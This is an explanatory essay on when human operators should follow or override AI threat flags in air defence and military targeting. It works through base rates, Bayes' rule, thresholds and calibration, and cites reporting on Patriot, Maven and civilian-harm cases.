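# Whether to Follow or Override an AI Threat Flag Under Time Pressure

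## What a threat flag is and what the operator has to decide

A threat flag is a machine's output that labels an object, person or event as hostile or dangerous and calls for a response. Air-defence radars, programs that recommend bombing targets and cameras that scan school corridors for guns all produce threat flags. Unless the machine acts by itself, a human operator has to act on the flag or reject it. The operator usually cannot trace how the machine got from the sensor data to the label, and may have only seconds or minutes to decide. The operator can kill people who threatened nobody by following a wrong flag, or let an attack through by rejecting a correct one.

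### From radar echo to red symbol

A Patriot battery is the US Army's main air and missile defence unit. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical battery has a radar set, an engagement control station, several launch stations, and vehicles for power and support. The radar might detect a low, fast object, which software then classifies as an incoming missile, changing its symbol on the crew's screen. The crew may know something the radar cannot measure, such as that a friendly jet is due to return along the same path.

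In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on Army air defence, describes what happens next. The radar detects and classifies the object, and people then add outside information and context. They apply the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed), and someone decides whether to fire. The crew does not decide alone. A battalion headquarters coordinates several control stations, and an air force authority above it grants permission to engage.

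The software step uses a classifier, a program that sorts objects into kinds. Modern classifiers usually compute a score first, say between 0 and 1, which rises as the object looks more like the threats the classifier was built to find. The software flags the object, turning its symbol red, only if the score reaches a threshold that somebody chose earlier. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a threat only if someone has checked the scores against what the objects turned out to be.

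Suppose ten objects are on the screen and three of them are hostile. The classifier gives the hostile ones 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. An airliner on an odd course gets 0.80, another airliner gets 0.55, and the remaining five objects score below 0.5. With the threshold at 0.9, the operator sees one correct flag, and the other two hostile objects are misses. With the threshold at 0.5, the operator sees five flags, three for the hostile objects and two false alarms for the airliners. No threshold avoids both kinds of error here, because one airliner scored higher than one of the hostile objects.

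Whoever sets the threshold decides, before any object appears, how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid a miss. Designers of safety-critical alarms mostly set it low because they consider a miss the worse failure. Commanders can set it too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, and concludes that its use in Gaza seems to have reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The flag also doesn't show how far a score is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, objects that score 0.81 and 0.99 get the same red symbol, unless the designers chose to display the number as well.

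### Where operators meet such flags

Air defence is the oldest and most widespread setting. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. Missile warning is closely related, and the Pentagon is trying to speed it up. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on a request to industry for software that combines radar, video, satellite imagery and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The software should produce these alerts within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The same alerts are meant to serve an analyst who makes the decision, a supervisor who watches a machine make it, or a fully automated process.

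Target recommendation allows more time. It relies on decision-support systems, software that recommends an action or a classification and leaves the decision to a person. The American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as combining radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type, rank them by importance and propose which unit should strike with which weapon. Israel's Gospel and Ukraine's Delta also turn large stores of military data into recommendations.

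Civilian guards work under the same arrangement on a smaller scale. Software flags what looks like a gun on a school's camera feed, or a checkpoint scanner flags a bag, and a guard has to decide whether to stop someone, search them or call the police.

The time pressure has different causes in these settings, which affects what anyone can do about it. At a Patriot console, the time available depends on the incoming missile. In target recommendation, the organisation often sets the pace. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war on Iran, or roughly 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by Klare. Some of those targets could move or shoot back, but a building usually stays where it is, and a commander can often take longer to examine it by accepting a slower campaign.

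*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said in September 2026 that Maven's users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Its users now include people who do not specialise in targeting. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has told its commands to give accounts to authorised personnel at every level. Many of these people will use Maven for supply or planning and never approve a strike, but the number who might one day face a machine's recommendation with little time to judge it has still grown a great deal.

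### Why the operator cannot see inside

A system is opaque, or a black box, when the operator cannot inspect or follow how it turns inputs into outputs. It can be opaque for three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Machine learning produces rules that no one wrote down. Engineers show the classifier many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier contains no line stating that a small, fast, diving object is a missile. An engineer who can read every one of the numbers may still be unable to state the rule they encode.

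Operators may not know a system's rules even when somebody wrote them down, because the rules are secret or because the operators work far from the people who built the system. Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy who learns how a classifier works can learn to fool it, and companies guard their products for commercial reasons. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, runs on conventional engineering logic. Hawley once asked one of the contractor's engineers where that logic came from, and was told that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded air where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. A crew that knew this history would have had a specific reason to doubt the automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, and the crew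 could have learned that history without reading any code.

Time pressure also makes a system opaque, because an operator with eight seconds cannot read even perfect documentation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this worry at a hearing in Washington in September. Developers are meanwhile promoting faster targeting, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) covers a product whose selling point is speed. Disclosure removes secrecy, but it does not make learned rules any more readable, and it does not help an operator who has no time to read during the engagement. The operator therefore has to gain any understanding of the system before the flag appears.

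### Four choices, and the decision made by default

The operator can follow the flag and take the action it calls for. The operator can also override the machine, either by refusing to engage something it flagged or by engaging something it did not flag. A third option is to delay the action and look for other evidence, such as a radio call, a second sensor or a flight schedule. Finally, the operator can pass the decision to someone with more authority or a wider view.

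Holding and referring the decision to a superior are often prudent, but both use time that is already short. The superior may also be looking at the same red symbol from the same classifier, and would then have no more evidence than the operator.

Doing nothing is also a decision, and its effect depends on the system's operating mode. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, so an operator who freezes has in effect overridden the flag. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, so freezing amounts to following the flag. To hold fire while checking the flag, the crew can simply wait in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode they must first halt the engagement. The operator can still abort a missile in flight, but that leaves a very small margin. An operator who has lost track of the mode does not know whether the system will fire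 without further input.

The line between the two arrangements is also less firm in practice. Bode and Watts distinguish five levels of human control. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. At the next three, they choose from a list that a program suggests, approve targets that a program has selected, or have only a limited time to veto an attack. At the lowest, the program attacks without them. Bode and Watts argue that in air defence the approval level tends to become the veto level, because even if the rules require a person's consent, that person has only a moment to object when the system runs at machine speed. Air defence allows the least time, so their argument applies less well to a planning cell that has an afternoon to decide. It does show why one cannot conclude much from a rule that a human must approve every engagement without knowing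 how long the human has to decide.

### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting it wrong

Much of the vocabulary for describing how operators use automation comes from two papers in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They write that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which are often frequent because nobody considered the base rate (the share of observed objects that really are threats) when setting the alarm threshold. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

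*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the person's intention to rely on it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An officer may trust a classifier but hold fire because the rules require visual identification, or distrust it but follow it because no other information is available. A commander therefore cannot predict what a crew will do from a trust questionnaire alone.

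The other much-cited definition of trust, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. The paper *Trust Us* combines the two definitions in a simple model of trust in AI, in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and then forms an intention.

Lee and See also use calibration and specificity to describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole system. A Patriot operator whose trust fits the system might rely on it heavily against ballistic missiles but much less on its labels for aircraft in crowded airspace.

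Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong output, for example by firing at an airliner because its symbol is red. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and a real missile gets through. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that in severe cases people side with the system even when they have contrary evidence.

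Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects machine advice that is good enough to accept and relies on their own judgment instead. It can persist even when the person has evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that the two errors are not simply opposite ends of one scale. Strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but an operator without the bias is not necessarily averse. That operator may be showing what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

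At the moment of decision, the operator does not know which of those cases applies, and a bad outcome does not prove afterwards that the operator made either error. Suppose that flags of a certain kind are correct 99 times in 100, and an operator with no other evidence follows one that is wrong. That operator relied on the machine about as much as its accuracy warranted and was unlucky. Following the flag would have been automation bias if such flags were usually false, or if the operator had ignored a radio call from a friendly aircraft.

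## How much a flag should change the operator's mind

The probability that a flag is right depends on how often the classifier flags real threats, how often it flags harmless objects, and how common real threats are. An operator who has heard only that the classifier is "95 per cent accurate" cannot work out that probability.

Suppose an air-defence classifier flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. A track is the path a radar plots for one object. On a quiet day, 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, so out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 harmless tracks, or 1,998. The crew sees 2,093 flags, of which 95, or about 4.5 per cent, are right.

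In a raid, 1 track in 5 might be hostile. Out of 1,000 tracks, the classifier would then flag 190 of the 200 hostile ones and 16 of the 800 harmless ones, so 190 of its 206 flags, or about 92 per cent, would be right. The classifier and its red symbol are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate.

The share of hostile tracks that are flagged is easily confused with the share of flagged tracks that are hostile. In the raid this mistake does little harm, because the two numbers happen to be close. On the quiet day, reading "flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks" as "95 per cent of flagged tracks are hostile" overstates the danger about twentyfold. Overall accuracy can also mislead. On the quiet day the classifier labels 98 per cent of all tracks correctly, but a machine that never flagged anything would label 99.9 per cent correctly and miss every attack.

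Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answers faster if one works in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (chance of a flag if hostile ÷ chance of a flag if harmless)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. On the quiet day, the odds of a hostile track start at 1 to 999, and the flag raises them to about 1 to 21. In the raid, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to about 12 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 12 to 1 give 12 ÷ 13, or about 92 per cent.

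A missing flag is evidence too. In the raid, the classifier leaves 794 tracks unflagged and 10 of them are hostile, so an unflagged track has a 1.3 per cent chance of being an attacker, down from 20 per cent.

### The bar for engaging

A probability does not settle what to do. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C1 the loss from a wrongful engagement and C2 the loss from a miss. An operator who engages risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × C1. One who holds fire risks p × C2. Engaging is the better choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which works out as

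p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful engagement is three times as bad as a miss, firing is justified only when the probability of a real threat is above 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. The raid flag meets this threshold at 92 per cent, and the quiet-day flag falls far short at 4.5 per cent. The quiet-day flag alone would justify firing only if a miss were more than 21 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. That could be true of a nuclear warhead, but hardly of a small drone heading for an empty field.

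The operator seldom knows the base rate precisely but does not need to. With this classifier and a bar of 75 per cent, a flag alone is enough if more than about 1 track in 17 is hostile. A crew just warned of a raid may be confident that the share is higher than that without knowing whether it is 1 in 5 or 1 in 8. If the share is near 1 in 17, the crew needs more evidence, and if there is time to get it, waiting may be better than either firing or letting the track go.

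C2 covers only the loss that firing would have prevented. If the interceptor hits half the time, firing averts half as much harm, and the threshold for firing in this example rises from 75 to about 86 per cent. C1 includes the deaths of people aboard a misidentified aircraft and the loss of a missile that the battery can no longer use against the next attacker.

The formula does not supply C1 and C2, and people will disagree about them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the Maven programme, reports that American planners expect to accept more error in a Pacific sea battle than on land, and certainly more than in a city. The argument put to her was that once a war has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave, the military can treat everything in a given box of sea as hostile. If the civilian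 ships have actually left, the base rate of threats is higher and the expected cost of a mistake is lower. But a fishing boat that never received the warning to leave is still harmless, and the planners' assumption makes it much more likely that someone will fire on it.

### Adding what the operator knows

Suppose that in the raid the crew calls a flagged track on the civil distress frequency and gets a plausible answer. Suppose also that half of all airliners would give such an answer, and one attacker in twenty would manage to fake one. An airliner is then ten times as likely as an attacker to give the answer, so the operator divides the odds that the track is hostile by ten, from about 12 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. That is a probability of roughly 54 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold, so the operator should override the flag and hold fire, even though the track is still slightly more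 likely to be hostile than not.

Counting tracks gives the same result. Assuming all the harmless tracks are airliners, the classifier raises 2,060 flags in a raid of 10,000 tracks, 1,900 on attackers and 160 on airliners. Of these flagged tracks, 95 attackers and 80 airliners give a plausible answer, so attackers make up 95 of the 175, or 54 per cent.

In the raid, a sign that an airliner is four times as likely as an attacker to show is enough to lower the probability that a flagged track is an attacker to the firing threshold. To fire on an unflagged track in the raid, the operator would need a sign that an attacker is about 235 times as likely as an airliner to show. On the quiet day, firing on even a flagged track requires a sign that an attacker is about 63 times as likely to show. So in these examples the operator can hold fire on modest doubt but needs more than a hunch that the classifier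 missed something to shoot.

The multiplication is valid only if the ten-to-one ratio holds among tracks the classifier has already flagged. A radio call probably meets this condition, since the classifier works from radar. A steady climb that the operator reads off the same radar screen may not. The classifier has already used the climb rate, and the airliners it wrongly flags are mostly the ones that are not climbing steadily. Half of all airliners may show the sign, but only a tenth of the flagged ones do, compared with a twentieth of the attackers. The sign is then only twice as likely from a flagged airliner as from an attacker, and the probability that the track is an attacker drops only to about 86 per cent. An operator who used the ten-to-one ratio would hold fire when the evidence supported engaging.

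An operator can make the same error when machines agree. On the quiet day, if a second classifier with the same error rates also flagged the track, the probability would rise from 4.5 to about 69 per cent, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If the second classifier only repeats what the first one found, the probability stays at 4.5 per cent, and adding more classifiers that do the same would not raise it.

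Modern displays make it hard to tell which of these has happened. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the American command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, and the number has since grown. Putting them on one map saves analysts a lot of work, but an operator may see several symbols agree without knowing whether they all came from the same satellite pass.

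Old records are a particular danger. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International that found the building lay inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. That history shows how a check could fail, though it does not prove what went wrong. If a database still listed the building as part of the base, a program using that database and an analyst consulting it would make the same mistake, so the analyst's check would not catch the error.

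### What moving the threshold does

The error rates used so far depend on a threshold that someone chose. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s and psychologists then applied to human observers, describes this choice. Hostile and harmless objects produce overlapping spreads of scores, and the distance between the spreads measures how well the classifier can tell the two kinds of object apart. Moving the threshold changes the mix of missed threats and false alarms but not that distance.

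If both spreads follow bell curves of equal width, the example classifier could run at any of these settings:

| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Flags that are right, quiet day | Flags that are right, raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 74% |
| As in the example | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 92% |
| High | 73% | 0.1% | 42% | 99.5% |

At the low setting, the system misses only 1 attacker in 100, but its flags are weaker evidence. In the raid, a flag alone falls just short of the 75 per cent bar. An operator who learned to act on flags at the middle setting and does not know that someone has lowered the threshold will fire on too many airliners. With so many false alarms, the crew may also start ignoring flags altogether. At the high setting, the operator can act on nearly every flag in the raid, but the system fails to flag 27 attackers in 100.

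These percentages are averages over all flagged tracks, and a track that only just reaches the threshold is less likely than average to be hostile. At the middle setting, an attacker is only about twice as likely as an airliner to get such a score, so the score multiplies the odds by about 2, not 47.5. In the raid, where airliners outnumber attackers four to one, that makes the track about 35 per cent likely to be hostile. The operator should override the flag, and would know to do so if the display showed the score. With only a red symbol, the operator has to treat the track as 92 per cent likely to be hostile, like any other flagged track.

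### What a displayed 94 per cent means

Some systems put a number beside the flag. An operator can take a figure of 94 per cent at face value only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 94 in 100 of the tracks it marks 94 per cent turn out to be hostile. Many classifiers' scores do not meet this standard.

Even a calibrated probability is reliable only under conditions like those in which engineers calibrated it. If half the tracks in their test data were hostile, a displayed 94 per cent means that the evidence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by about 16. In the raid, where 1 track in 5 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of about 80 per cent, and on the quiet day about 1.5 per cent. The operator also has to know whether the software has already adjusted for the current base rate. If it has, an operator who lowers the 94 per cent because the day is quiet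 is adjusting for the base rate a second time.

A perfectly calibrated system can still be useless. If 20 per cent of the tracks in a raid are hostile, a program that gives every track a 20 per cent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the crew decide which ones to shoot at. Checking calibration also requires knowing what the objects really were, and after a strike nobody may ever find out.

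Armed forces have been slow to take any of this up. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that interprets satellite and aerial images, strongly favours using more computer vision. Yet in *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson finds "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores" in military and intelligence work. An operator with no rule for treating a score of 94 differently from a score of 80 will probably take both as a yes.

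### When the test no longer describes the war

All of these calculations take the 95 and 2 per cent from a test that may have taken place somewhere quite different from where the operator is working. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

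A classifier's errors in unfamiliar conditions are hard to notice because it usually keeps producing confident outputs, even though some are now wrong, according to the advocacy group ARI. When US forces first used Maven to follow refugee movements in Ukraine, its training data came mainly from Afghanistan, and it was of little use until the team added satellite images of Ukraine. Retraining can be quick. Manson describes the team in 2022 asking its contractors for better algorithms overnight. But the approval process can slow it down. Pierson complains that the usual process freezes a model at the version that passed.

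A modest decline in the classifier's performance can change the decision. If new conditions cut the example classifier's detection rate from 95 to 60 per cent and raise its false flags from 2 to 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to 6. In the raid, a flag is then right 60 per cent of the time instead of 92. The bar for following a flag is still 75 per cent, so an operator who should have followed a bare flag before the decline should now refuse it, even though the screen looks the same.

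Enemies also try to cause such failures. ARI distinguishes two methods of particular concern. In data poisoning, the enemy corrupts the classifier's training examples so that it reliably mislabels some kind of object, for instance by labeling civilian vehicles as military. In the other method, the enemy alters the object itself. Researchers did this by putting pieces of tape on a stop sign, which an image-recognition system then confidently read as a speed limit sign. Testing a system on objects that nobody has tampered with doesn't show how often it will err against an enemy who has studied it.

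The operator's own evidence is just as open to deception. In the raid, the radio answer cut the odds of an attack by a factor of ten because only one attacker in twenty could fake it. Once attackers learn that a calm voice on the distress frequency gives them more time, and half of them manage to fake one, an answer is equally likely from either side. It is then no longer evidence either way, and the probability of an attack goes back to 92 per cent.

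### Accuracy figures from the field

An operator needs to know what share of threats the system flags and what share of harmless objects it flags, but these rates are rarely public for a system in service. Maven has the fullest record, largely because of Manson's reporting, but even that record is incomplete.

Maven's first deployments came at the end of 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) gives a much worse figure from Manson's account of the early work in Somalia, where more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The settings differed, but both figures could be true of one system. A system that correctly labels 80 out of 100 real objects, but also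 marks 100 clouds and rocks as something of interest, has found 80 per cent of what was there, while only 44 per cent of its detections are right. The early algorithms did make such mistakes, taking clouds for flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later the software took trees for people. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recalls that the first version was "picking up everything".

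In tests published by 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The models have changed since, but these figures are still the clearest public comparison between the system and its users.

*Point, click, destroy* reports a more useful number for applying Bayes' rule. Long after Maven's arrival in Ukraine, the software still made ten false detections per square kilometre, or 1,000 over 100 square kilometres. If that area held 20 real targets and Maven found them all, only about 2 per cent of its detections would be correct. An analyst with an afternoon to sift through the list could still find it useful, but nobody could responsibly order a strike from it without checking it first.

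Newer publications mostly measure something other than these two rates. The NGA, which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but that phrase gives neither rate. The 2026 CSIS explainer reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but it gives no accuracy figure. Bateman and Manson describe recognition software on board drones only roughly. They report that it could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer in tests, but that target recognition on these drones has not yet succeeded.

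Even an excellent detection rate may not show whether a flagged object is a threat. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports the account of the survivor, who lost an arm and says that he and his two dead friends were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, whoever the men were. A test of how well it finds vehicles would count this as a success, but would not measure how many vehicles on that road carried fighters. Pierson points out that for intelligence analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting can depend on whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90.

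Shabibi tried to judge the flags from the outside by their results, using the monitoring group Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), strikes rose from 64 to 153 in the two years after Maven arrived, and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties went from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5. These figures are evidence against any claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian harm there. But Washington had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the figures can't be used to determine whether Maven's flags were better or worse than the judgments they replaced.

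### Should the operator simply obey a better machine?

Some of Maven's builders think the comparison with people is already settled. Kraus reports that one of them, recalling a 2011 friendly-fire incident, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A careful version of the argument starts from the premise that the machine is right more often than the operator. Most of their disagreements are then the operator's mistakes, so overriding makes results worse on average, and an operator who wants the best results should never do it.

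This is a good argument against overriding on a hunch. In the earlier example of a raid with 10,000 tracks, 1,900 flags were correct and 160 were wrong. If a wrongful engagement counts as three misses, an operator who obeys every flag commits 160 wrongful engagements, for a loss of 480. An operator who rejects one flag in ten without real evidence spares 16 airliners but lets 190 attackers through, which raises the loss to 622 (144 × 3 + 190).

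But the argument fails when the operator has the radio answer. Holding fire on the 175 flagged tracks that answer plausibly spares 80 airliners and lets 95 attackers through. The operator is wrong in more than half of these overrides, and the total number of errors goes up. The loss still falls from 480 to 335, because shooting down an airliner is the worse error. Comparing accuracy alone would favour the machine. That would be correct if the two errors were equally bad, because the threshold for firing would then be 50 per cent. These tracks, at 54 per cent likely to be attackers, would exceed it, and the operator should obey the flag.

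An operator can improve on a more accurate machine by overriding it when the operator has evidence the machine did not use and that evidence is strong enough to move the probability across the threshold for engaging. Overriding can also help when the machine's probability is correct but the losses are unusual. For example, a classifier may correctly give a 92 per cent probability that a track is hostile but have no information about a hospital under the point of interception. At that probability, engaging stops making sense once a wrongful engagement is about 12 times as bad as a miss, and only someone who knows about the hospital can judge whether it is.

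Overriding a flag cannot help when the operator is rereading data that the machine already classifies more accurately, or when the evidence against the flag is too weak to outweigh the base rate. Even excellent analysts looking at the same image as a better classifier will sometimes catch its mistakes but also overrule many correct flags, unless they can tell the two apart.

Conversely, a machine that is less accurate than the operator may still deserve to be heeded. In Somalia, an algorithm that had been wrong more than half the time spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view of an imminent drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. In both cases the machine supplied evidence that the person lacked, which is a reason to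 look at the screen again regardless of which is more accurate on average. Pierson would build the whole workflow around this, with machines detecting first and people judging what the detection means.

The case for following a flag is weakest when conditions have changed, because the machine's better record comes from conditions that no longer hold. ARI argues for keeping people involved because they can recognise tampering that fools an algorithm, such as tape on a stop sign. Yet the same paper warns that operators cannot be relied on to spot such failures in real time. Both points seem partly right. A crew with ten seconds will rarely work out that a particular symbol is spoofed, but it can know before the shift begins that the classifier has never been tested in snow, or that the enemy started faking civilian transponder signals last week, and give every flag less weight.

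## What can be checked in the seconds available

An incoming missile gets closer while the operator waits for the result of a check. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the check could reveal and how much the delay lowers the chance of stopping a real attacker.

In the raid from the earlier examples, a flagged track is 92 per cent likely to be an attacker, and a wrongful engagement counts as a loss of 3 and a miss as a loss of 1. Engaging at once has an expected loss of 0.23, which is 3 times the 7.8 per cent chance that the track is an airliner. Suppose a check, such as comparing the track with filed flight plans, finds a civilian sign for 90 per cent of airliners and 9 per cent of attackers. Among 2,060 flagged tracks, the sign appears on 144 of the 160 airliners and 171 of the 1,900 attackers. A track with the sign is 54 per cent likely to be an attacker, which is below the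 75 per cent needed to fire, so the operator holds fire. A track without the sign is 99 per cent likely to be an attacker, so the operator fires.

This policy shoots down 16 airliners and lets 171 attackers through. The loss is 16 × 3 + 171 = 219, or 0.11 per track, so the check saves about 0.13 per track before the delay is counted. The delay matters only for the attackers that the operator goes on to engage, which are 1,729 of the 2,060 tracks, or 84 per cent. If waiting lowers the chance of interception by d, it adds 0.84 × d to the loss. Waiting therefore pays if

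d < 0.127 ÷ 0.84, or about 15 percentage points

The calculation assumes that a prompt shot always hits, that the check takes only time, and that the sign is ten times as common among flagged airliners as among flagged attackers. If a prompt shot hits only 8 times in 10, the limit rises to about 17 points, because holding fire on a real attacker then loses a smaller chance of a hit.

The radio call from the earlier example justifies a shorter wait. A plausible answer is as strong a sign of an airliner as a matching flight plan, but only half of airliners give a plausible answer. Waiting for one is therefore worthwhile only if the wait lowers the chance of interception by less than about 8 percentage points.

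A check isn't worth even one second if the operator would make the same decision whatever the result. On the quiet day, a flagged track is 4.5 per cent likely to be hostile, and the absence of the civilian sign raises that only to about 30 per cent, so the operator would hold fire either way. In the raid with the classifier at its high threshold, a flagged track that shows the sign is still about 95 per cent likely to be an attacker, so the operator would fire even after seeing it.

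To convert percentage points into seconds, an operator needs to know how the chance of interception changes with time. It often stays nearly level, then drops sharply once an interceptor can no longer reach the target. A ten-second check that begins 30 seconds before that point barely lowers the chance of interception, though it may rule out a second shot if the first one misses. If the same check begins only five seconds before that point, it finishes too late for any interception. The operator therefore needs to know the time left to launch, which is shorter than the time to impact. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, d is close to zero, and almost any check that could change the decision is worth making.

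### How long it takes to understand the screen

The operator has to understand the situation before choosing a check. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At an air-defence console, the operator might perceive a track's height, speed and heading, comprehend that it is following an airline route, and project whether it will pass the defended site or hit it.

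Much of the evidence on how quickly people can take in a situation comes from research on drivers taking over from an automated car. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. They could put cars in the correct lane after watching for about 3 seconds. They stopped getting better at counting the cars at about 7 seconds and at placing them at about 12, but their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

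These times mostly concern perception. Drivers need speed judgments to foresee collisions, so those judgments bear on projection, but participants did not have to interpret the traffic or act on it. They were also watching attentively from the first frame. An operator who looks up from another task would probably need longer, while one who has followed the same track for two minutes already has much of the relevant information when the flag appears. Participants who felt short of time did not necessarily do worse, so an operator's sense of being ready may also be unreliable.

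Studies that required drivers to act give a similar range. In earlier work that Lu and colleagues review, few drivers handled a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, and many more did with 5 or 8. In another simulator study, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. Claims Journal (2017) reports research by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A time limit based on the average driver would be too short for many.

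### Does hurry make people follow the machine?

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that participants under time pressure depended more on an automated aid when searching for targets in a simulated drone task. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. An earlier experiment, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), also found that time pressure increased dependence.

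*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the 2008 result with 2022 work by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey that found less reliance under time pressure. In one of Rieger and Manzey's experiments, people screened luggage X-rays with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. According to Salatino and colleagues, the shorter limit affected performance with or without the aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. An operator can evidently distrust an aid in general and still accept many of its mistakes.

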